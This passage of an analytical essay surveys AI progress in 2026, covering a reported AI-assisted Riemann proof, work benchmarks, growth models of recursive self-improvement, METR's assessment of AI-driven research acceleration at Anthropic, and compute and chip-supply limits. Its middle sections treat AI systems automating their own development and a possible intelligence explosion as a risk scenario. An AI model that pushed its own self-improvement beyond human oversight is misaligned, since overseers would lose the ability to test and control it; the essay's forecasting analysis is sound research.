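| A stronger Navier–Stokes result | Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, November | A claim; the proof needs a numerical certificate that they had not released |
| Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, November | Verified in Lean |
| Generalised Riemann Hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude, November | Alpöge says that his proof covers it; the joint statement certifies only the original |

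Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster* notes that the certificate is missing from the Navier–Stokes files. Credit for OpenAI's September result is also disputed. Buckmaster says the company followed the route he and Alpöge had been taking. Others accuse it of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, which OpenAI denies.

Few people expected the Riemann proof so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Clay Institute's prize problems by the end of 2026. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Anthropic said in August that it did not expect Claude's methods to succeed.

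It is harder to judge how much of the research the AI did. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and he admits that his summary of these parts "might make zero sense". ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt as saying that no human understands the proof yet. So an AI system did this research under expert direction. That direction may have been essential, because choosing a promising approach is a large part of research.

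People might be able to solve the problem without AI. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof on the same day. He had worked without AI for almost 12 years, while Alpöge and Claude took about six weeks. Masullo's former supervisor considers his proof credible, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*.

Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that Jonathan Keating of Oxford said OpenAI's quasi-Riemann proof combined many things people had already toyed with, but called the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis several orders of magnitude more shocking. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI suggests that the ability may not extend much beyond abstract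 fields, so that models solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Evidence from less tidy work is needed to settle how far the ability extends.

### Paid work and open-ended research

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* explains that human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The benchmark has 240 projects representing more than 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, so the average project would take a professional at least 25 hours.

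When the benchmark launched in late 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored only 2.5%, and GPT-5 scored 1.7%, according to United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, about twice the score of the next-best model, The Decoder reported. Christiano told his Toronto audience in November that the rate had risen from under 2% to about 40% in a year. The benchmark's published results support a steep rise but not the 40% figure, which would mean that the score had more than doubled again after July. The rise to 16.1% is still a more than sixfold improvement in about eight months, on work for which software can't simply check the answer.

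A high score would still not show that AI could replace a profession. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the benchmark tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, whereas much of a real job is working out what needs doing.

Some evidence suggests that AI is improving at many kinds of work besides coding and mathematics. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 ratings from experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 job tasks. They found gradual improvement across many kinds of work and few sudden jumps confined to a few kinds. The study covers only tasks that a language model could attempt in text.

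Data from inside AI companies suggests that AI can handle only much shorter tasks than METR's trend implies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures on how often AI completes the tasks that researchers at OpenAI and Google actually give it. The tasks that AI completed 80% of the time were about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustments, and 9 minutes long at Google. Estimates that extend METR's trend using the Epoch index were 33 and 41 times higher.

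Part of that gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, while a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times faster. The messiness of real work could plausibly explain the remaining factor of three or four. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. This is probably his best evidence, though researchers may delegate harder tasks as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

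Current models seem particularly weak at judgement. In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

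### Learning on the job and physical skill

A new employee becomes more useful over the first six months by learning from the work. An AI agent can normally carry lessons forward only by writing notes and rereading them, because developers stop changing a model's parameters when training ends. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which reflects this limit. The newer benchmarks hardly measure the ability to learn from experience, because they consist of separate tasks and doing one doesn't help an agent with the next. Frequent new models partly make up for this, but they can't supply what an agent would learn from months inside a particular laboratory or company.

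These results are even weaker evidence of physical skill, because they all concern work on a computer. Reinforcement learning needs many scored attempts. A program can try a proof thousands of times overnight, but a robot that drops a glass breaks it, and a person has to clean up before the robot can try again. Simulations help to the extent that they match real objects. A system without physical skill could still be superhuman at designing drugs or engines, but it would have to wait for people to build and test its designs.

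### The case that language models are the wrong route

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, has argued for years that language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and he repeated this in September 2026. One of his arguments is that their errors compound. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step and never recovers, its chance of completing n steps correctly is (1 − e)ⁿ. At an error rate of one in a thousand, it completes 1,000 steps correctly about 37% of the time and 10,000 steps almost never.

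The mathematics is correct, but models can recover from errors. An agent that runs its code and sees it fail can correct it, and Lean rejects a faulty step before anything else depends on it. METR's figures don't fit the argument well either. If Opus 4.6 made fatal errors at a constant rate and succeeded on half of 12-hour tasks, it should succeed on about 93% of 70-minute tasks, but it succeeds on about 80%. It apparently fails some fairly short tasks for reasons other than length.

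LeCun also argues that text contains too little about the physical world, and that AI needs a "world model" that predicts what will happen in its surroundings. In a 2022 interview, he said that no model trained on text would ever learn that when somebody pushes a table, an object on it moves too. By 2023, language models could correctly say what happens to the object. His broader point may still be right, since carrying a table down a flight of stairs is much harder than describing how one moves.

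Marcus has a better record on details. In 2025 he and his co-author Ernest Davis mocked a forecast that within 12 months AI would do a reasonable job on most of the messiest intellectual tasks that take people over an hour. A year later models were completing much longer software tasks, but the leading agent on the Remote Labor Index was still failing more than 90% of projects. Those projects take people much longer than an hour, so this isn't an exact test of the forecast, but he seems to have been right about messy work. In May 2026 Marcus said he thought models also could not watch a new two-hour film and discuss its plot sensibly. METR's software tasks and the Riemann proof don't test that ability.

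His more interesting claim is that much of the recent progress comes from attaching conventional software, such as code interpreters and proof checkers, to language models. The Riemann proof is an example, because nobody could have trusted 17 million lines of model output without Lean. But an AI system that includes a proof checker is still an AI system, and developers can attach as many such tools as they like. The objection matters most for how general these systems are, because no software can check whether a research question was worth asking or whether a negotiation went as well as it could have. The results from late 2026 are still poor on that kind of work.

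## Whether AI can speed up its own improvement

AI research is intellectual work, so a system that did it well could help build its own successor. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do more of that research. If this keeps speeding up progress, the result is an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion, because AI could do a growing share of the research while each further advance gets harder to find.

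### Good's argument

In his 1965 paper, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design even better ones. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

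The argument gives a reason to expect a long series of improvements, but no reason to expect large ones. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. The series never ends, yet no machine in it is more than about 21% better than the first. Chalmers therefore added a premise that, if true, keeps the gains from shrinking. His proportionality thesis holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

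Chalmers also discussed a version based on speed. If designers run on the computers they are improving, and the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year and the third takes six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years. This assumes that later doublings need no more work than the first.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes that assumption in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, so later ones take more work. His best example is the computer chip. Engineers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but by the 2010s this took roughly 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only steady gains in performance, for example in chess.

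Thorstad is right that nobody should take the proportionality thesis for granted. But the number of human chip researchers could only grow as fast as companies could train and pay them, whereas better AI software would itself add to the research workforce. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on whether that workforce grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

### A race between labour and difficulty

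Economists have a simple model for this race:

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

S is the level of AI software, meaning how much capability developers get from a fixed amount of compute. L is research labour, and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and is usually below 1 because they get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β measures how quickly progress gets harder as software improves.

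If AI does all the research and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. L is then proportional to S, so the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which is usually written as r > 1, where r = λ/β.

The table sets β at 0.5 and assumes that the first doubling of S takes six months. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient.

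| Who does the research | r | Tenth doubling takes | All ten take |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.2 | 3 months | 45 months |
| AI | 1.0 | 6 months | 60 months |
| AI | 0.7 | 15 months | 100 months |
| A human team of fixed size | Not relevant | 136 months | 449 months |

Only the first row is an explosion. If its growth continued unchecked, S would become infinite after about 90 months, which is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. The third row is a slowdown, but the AI researchers still finish in a little over eight years what would take the human team 37. So automating research could matter enormously even if r is below 1. (A real human workforce would grow, which would narrow the gap.)

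Nobody has measured r for research done by AI, because there has been so little of it. Published estimates come from human research and compare how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. If both doubled every year, r would be about 1. Epoch AI's researchers found values above and below 1 for different kinds of software, including about 0.8 for Stockfish. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, found tentative evidence in 2025 that r is above 1 for AI software. A later Forethought model used 1.2 as its middle value and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which covers outcomes from a marked slowdown to a very sharp explosion.

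These estimates also share a weakness, which is that researchers' compute for experiments grew along with the human workforce. If the extra compute contributed to the progress, r for labour alone is lower than estimated.

### The compute bottleneck

An AI researcher with a clever idea still has to test it, which often means training a model. A million such researchers sharing today's chips would spend a lot of time waiting. One way to represent this is a constant-elasticity function, which combines labour L and experimental compute K into research output Y:

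Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. At ρ = 0, extra labour can raise output without limit, but when ρ is negative, the scarcer input constrains output. In that case, if K stays at 1 while L grows without end, the L term approaches zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
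| −1 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| −0.5 | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| 0 | 3.2 times | No limit |

If compute is fixed, any negative value of ρ eventually ends an explosion, because research output levels off while problems keep getting harder. The amount of progress before then depends heavily on the value of ρ. A fourfold gain in output might fade quickly, while a 32-fold gain could be enough to produce systems far beyond today's. But with ten times the labour, output is similar in every row, so it is hard to infer the limit from the early stages of automation.

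In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily labour and compute can replace each other in AI research. They used a decade of data on four AI developers, which is too little to settle the matter, and their results depended on how they set up the model. In one version, labour and compute replaced each other easily, so compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion. When they accounted for the growing amount of compute needed for experiments near the size of the leading models, the two could hardly replace each other. Davidson argued in the same year for a substitution parameter between about −0.2 and 0, partly because skilled researchers can run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop failures early. Those skills would help less if important methods can be judged only at full scale.

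### What AI already does inside the companies

AI companies now use their own models for much of their research. Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that humans still supervised this work. Anthropic also used its own models to produce the ratings. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028 and says it is "making strong progress", according to The Indian Express. This goal is commercial as well as scientific. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's stock market filing as making recursive self-improvement the company's core business plan and warning that it will lose to rivals without it.

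Figures for how much code AI produces are hard to interpret. In July 2026, METR (2026) estimated what an eightfold rise in code output might mean for Anthropic's researchers. Under a standard production function, their overall gain would be 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times, if they had previously spent half their time on code. The estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 times if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. All of these figures assume that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing.

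Employees' own estimates are far higher. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff using the best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as without AI, on average. The Indian Express adds that this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and a faster individual does not make the whole company equally fast.

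There were already doubts about lower figures. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely that the gain was literally fourfold. Anthropic would then have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without any AI, including in meetings and when thinking. METR had also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

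The staff could be roughly right about a 12-fold gain in their own work, though, even if the company gains much less. In the compute model above, 12 times the labour with the same chips multiplies research output by only 2.4 at ρ = −0.5 and by 3 at ρ = −0.2.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, along with figures for training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that the effort took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models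 for the work.

METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and, if so, how much of the change was due to AI. For the first question, it used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or about two years of progress at the old rate in one year.

METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Mowshowitz quotes the main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the project's staff hold this view, but some disagree.

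It is harder to tell what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that it wasn't faster growth in training compute, since Anthropic's compute had been growing before the change too. METR's guess, with substantial uncertainty, is that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and it thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading of that guess, Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before if AI did none of the research.

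The timing gives some support for this. Rodriguez points out that the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. Interviews also support it. One researcher described colleagues finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas to see which ones worked. But METR heard that research was faster mainly because AI was assisting researchers, rather than contributing fully autonomously, although it saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's finding in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

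METR also looked for anything likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or new algorithms. It found no significant obstacle, but it is not confident because its assessment changed several times as it got more information.

Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this information could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

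### How much of the doubling is real

Outsiders can examine only the benchmark result, and it is fairly sensitive to choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that alternative methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, although Rodriguez adds that almost all were near 2. The result also depends on three internal models that outsiders cannot test. Infobae notes that the figure was 1.7 in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, before METR added data on unreleased models.

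Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, interpreted the same scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and larger runs tend to bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that, Ord put the acceleration at about 1.4 times. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the main one that Anthropic had left in. That fairly describes METR's reasoning, but readers still can't see the other reasons.

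The apparent acceleration could also be a return to normal after unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025. METR gets only 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have understated its progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If Anthropic was only catching up, the case for AI-driven acceleration is weaker.

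Progress has also sped up before for reasons that didn't require AI systems to do research. Epoch AI links the speed-up that came with reasoning models to several changes over the same few months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more compute spent on each answer. That speed-up falls within METR's baseline period, so it can't explain the later change, but it shows that a new training method can steepen the curve by itself.

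The most important doubt about the index is that its tasks are easy to check. Newsroom America cites choosing a new research direction as an example of work that is hard to train models to do because success is slow to confirm. Models did badly on METR's November tests of judgement, which supports this. If research increasingly depends on such choices, progress on easy-to-check tasks overstates how much AI can speed up research as a whole.

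Some of METR's caveats point the other way. A few growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes missed growth in practical effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where growth in scores has not sped up much even though AI has begun to help solve famous problems.

Evidence from elsewhere is less dramatic. Naam's figures from OpenAI, for example, show slow growth. METR's figures cover a different company and measure something different, so both could be right. The safest reading of the public evidence seems to be an acceleration of 1.4 to 2 times at Anthropic. AI probably caused much of it, but the 80% figure is little more than an informed guess.

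### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had already defined a warning line for this kind of acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
2. AI doing the research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

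In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) finds that Anthropic was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

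In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the warning line.

Anthropic's position changed within weeks. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, reports that Anthropic warned in its early November listing documents that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. She thought Anthropic had already met it. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic states in a later filing that it has crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. McCandlish had also promised a separate report with the company's own analysis.

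Companies rarely admit this while selling shares, although investors might well welcome it. The admission adds less independent support for METR's figure than it seems to, because both rely on the same internal data.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet an explosion

One doubling in the speed of AI progress isn't enough to tell whether an intelligence explosion is happening. A car that goes from 50 to 100 kilometres an hour has sped up, but it may then stay at 100. In an explosion, each increase in speed would cause another, and each would come sooner than the last.

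In the growth model, the pace can jump when AI starts to do research, even if r is only 0.7. The added AI labour raises the growth rate, then harder problems slowly lower it again. For a while, this would look the same as the beginning of an explosion. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used a higher threshold for rapid acceleration, asking experts about a pace more than three times the earlier one, but even that would not by itself prove that the process was feeding itself.

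Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links:

1. **More capable AI supplies more research labour.** Davidson thinks this link is much stronger than he had believed, since a moderate rise in capability brought a large rise in useful labour.
2. **More labour produces more research overall.** He considers this link somewhat stronger than before, because a shortage of compute did not prevent the doubling. It could still become a limit later.
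3. **More research produces more capable AI.** He has revised this only a little. Part of the recent progress came from research being easier than expected, for instance in reinforcement learning.

The table for the compute bottleneck shows how much we can learn about ρ from the second link. At ρ = −1, even unlimited labour would only double research output, so a doubling produced by a finite amount of extra labour would rule that value out. A doubling takes about six times the labour at ρ = −0.5 and four to five times at ρ = −0.2. Nobody can measure Anthropic's effective labour precisely enough to tell those two cases apart, although the ceiling on research output is 4 times its current level in the first and 32 times in the second.

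The conditions at Anthropic also differ from the explosion Davidson has in mind, in which software improves itself on fixed compute. Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout the period. METR could rule out *faster* growth in compute as the cause of the acceleration, but it could not observe what would happen if compute stopped growing.

Davidson concludes that METR's findings are strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow, which he thinks could go either way. That seems right, and it explains how informed people can change their forecasts a lot without agreeing about an explosion. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A figure near 2 is far above that forecast, whatever the value of r.

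Those who expect an explosion soon usually extend the recent trend. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Rodriguez describes a sequence in which two years of progress take one year, then six months, then three months, then six weeks. This is Chalmers's speed argument again, with the time for each step halving, and it too works only if problems don't get harder quickly enough to use up the extra labour.

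Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, instead extrapolates from Anthropic's own automation figures. He projects that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that near-full automation is plausible by the end of that year. The automated share of the work has risen fast, but six months of data is a short record. The last tasks to be automated may also be the ones that need judgement, and until then they would limit the overall speed of research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their usual speed, the whole would go only ten times as fast.

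The disagreement would narrow if outsiders could track the pace of progress at several companies for another year. If the pace rose from two to three and then four times the old rate, with no matching change in the growth of compute, it would be hard to explain without a feedback loop. If it settled near two, that would suggest a large but limited gain from better tools. METR has seen no strong bottlenecks, so it regards further acceleration as a significant risk.

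### Whether superintelligence needs an explosion

Superintelligence does not require an explosion. If today's methods can reach that level, steady progress would eventually get there, provided that people kept funding it. In the growth model, AI researchers with r at 0.7 reach the same thousandfold gain less than five years after those with r at 1.2. Even the fixed-size human team reaches it. Davidson estimates that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast without an explosion.

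Self-improvement could become necessary in practice if human researchers reach a point where further progress needs ideas they can't find, or more researchers than any society could train. AI systems would then have to do the research themselves, though the pace of progress might stay steady or fall. There has been no sign of such a barrier so far, but anyone who expects current methods to stall soon has reason to take the possibility seriously.

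An intelligence explosion would not guarantee superintelligence. It could run out of compute first. It might also improve only programming and related skills, if these turn out to be weakly linked to other abilities. Chalmers left open whether they are.

An intelligence explosion would mainly change the timetable. Suppose one developer is three months ahead of its nearest rival, which is a modest lead at the old pace. If progress became ten times as fast for both, those three months would contain two and a half years of advances at the old rate, perhaps enough that no competitor could match the leader. Faster progress would also put pressure on safety work. A six-week test of a new model is manageable when models arrive twice a year. If a better one arrived every month, the company would have to choose between skipping the test and leaving its best model unused while rivals moved ahead.

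## Chips, power, money and the decision to build

Even software that improves itself needs chips, buildings and electricity, and somebody has to pay for them. Superintelligence therefore depends on decisions by investors, governments and a few manufacturers, as well as by the companies that want to build it.

### How much compute a leading model takes

The compute that goes into training a model is the product of four numbers:

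training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds of training

OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs, the type of chip most AI developers use, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). As an illustration, if 100,000 chips that could each perform 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days, they would perform about 9 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly 40 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.

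The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year when Epoch AI studied it in 2024. By comparison, mobile phone use only doubled each year during its fastest spread in the 1980s, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*. Part of the growth in compute came from longer training. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training duration grew 26% to 50% a year in the past and will grow only 10% to 20% a year from now on. Many runs already take more than 100 days, and a developer that trains for a year risks finishing with an outdated method. Future growth therefore has to come mostly from more and better chips.

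The supply of chips is growing less than fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

AI developers' use of compute can grow faster than the world's supply for a while if they take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their combined use started at a quarter of the total and quadrupled each year while the total grew 2.6-fold, they would need all of it in a little over three years. Their growth will probably have to slow by about 2028, unless chip production grows faster.

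Developers are also getting more out of each chip. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. This growth matters for the scenario of a million AI researchers, because running them takes compute too.

### What could limit growth before 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030. These are its middle estimates, and the ranges around them are wide.

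| Constraint | Largest possible run, in operations |
|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁹ |
| Chip production | 9 × 10²⁹ |
| Training data | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | 3 × 10³¹ |

Latency is the unavoidable delay in each training step, which has to pass through the network's layers in order before the chips exchange results and the next step can begin. Adding chips lets each step process more data, but beyond some point the extra data stops helping, and the number of steps that fit into a few months limits the training run.

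Power is the tightest constraint, and the study concluded that it would probably still allow training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations. The Decoder notes that this is about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, a jump similar to the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If compute grows fourfold a year, training runs would reach that size 6.6 years after GPT-4's release, in late 2029.

Power still looks like the hardest of the four. In April 2025 Epoch AI projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors (PYMNTS, *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*). Epoch AI thought companies could probably get the chips and the money but might not get the electricity. New power lines and power stations often take longer to build than a data centre.

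Even that machine might fall short of the 2024 figure. Epoch AI projected its speed at 2 × 10²² operations a second. Running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, it would perform about 7 × 10²⁸ operations, a third of the earlier study's estimate of what was feasible. A developer could make up the difference by training for most of a year, spreading the run over several sites, or using less precise numbers so that each chip does more operations a second.

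The supply of memory chips also limits production. An AI processor needs a constant flow of data, which it gets from stacks of high-bandwidth memory mounted next to it. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of this memory. Without enough memory, extra processors would sit idle much of the time.

Training data is harder to judge. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2024) that about 300 trillion tokens (word fragments) of usable public text exist, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032. Reinforcement learning weakens this limit because a model can produce its own attempts at a task, but it needs good tasks with reliable scoring. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that by spring 2026 it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. When it did check, it found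 problems with more than 10% of the tasks in use.

None of these limits seems likely to stop growth completely before 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reaches a similar conclusion. It lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons the trend might break.

### Why a few companies control the supply of chips

Some steps in making an AI chip have very few possible suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips. Google designs its own with Broadcom, which shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count. Nvidia and Broadcom both leave the manufacturing to other companies. TSMC, whose main factories are in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips.

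TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These machines print circuit patterns onto silicon with light, and finer patterns need shorter wavelengths. The machines produce the light by hitting tiny droplets of molten tin with a laser tens of thousands of times a second, and they focus it with mirrors that only the German company Zeiss can make. A rival would have to master all of this to make a competitive chip, which would probably take many years even with unlimited money.

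Because production is so concentrated, an earthquake or a war in Taiwan could cut off most of the world's supply of advanced AI chips. The concentration also lets a few governments limit who can get the chips and the machines that make them. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since 2022, and the Netherlands has not allowed ASML to sell its extreme-ultraviolet machines there. Chinese manufacturers use older machines and expose each layer several times, which is slower and produces more defective chips.

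In Chapter 8 of *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software is none of these things, and anyone can copy it across a border in seconds. He adds that chips could enforce rules themselves. For example, a chip could report its location, connect only to chips on an approved list, or stop working unless it regularly received a new licence.

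This kind of control weakens over time because the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it falls fourfold each year. At that rate, work that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in five years. Controlling chips could therefore hold back each year's most advanced systems, but it could not keep any particular level of ability out of reach for long.

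### What would happen if investment fell

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion in November in the largest stock market listing in history. That would pay for about two years of compute at the third-quarter rate, or less than one year if spending kept quadrupling annually. Revenue covers some of the cost, but growth at this pace needs investors who expect much larger profits later.

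Suppose they changed their minds and budgets stopped growing. Compute would then increase only as chips improved. If each dollar bought 40% more compute every year, a 10,000-fold increase would take 27 years instead of 6.6.

A crash would probably delay superintelligence less than that comparison suggests. Existing chips would keep working for several years, and a bankrupt company's data centre would go to a new owner at a lower price. Researchers would also keep finding ways to do more with the same hardware, although more slowly, because they could run fewer experiments. So heavy investment is a precondition for superintelligence within a few years, but probably not for superintelligence at some point this century.

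### Companies and states in a race

Training a model on 100,000 chips takes a deliberate decision by someone who wants the result. Several companies want it, though many of their leaders also say they would prefer to go more slowly. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development deliberately. The AI Daily Brief lists Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki among them. The signatories argued that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone.

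*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company three months ahead can stop for three months before a rival catches up. If it stops for longer, it has to trust the rival to stop too.

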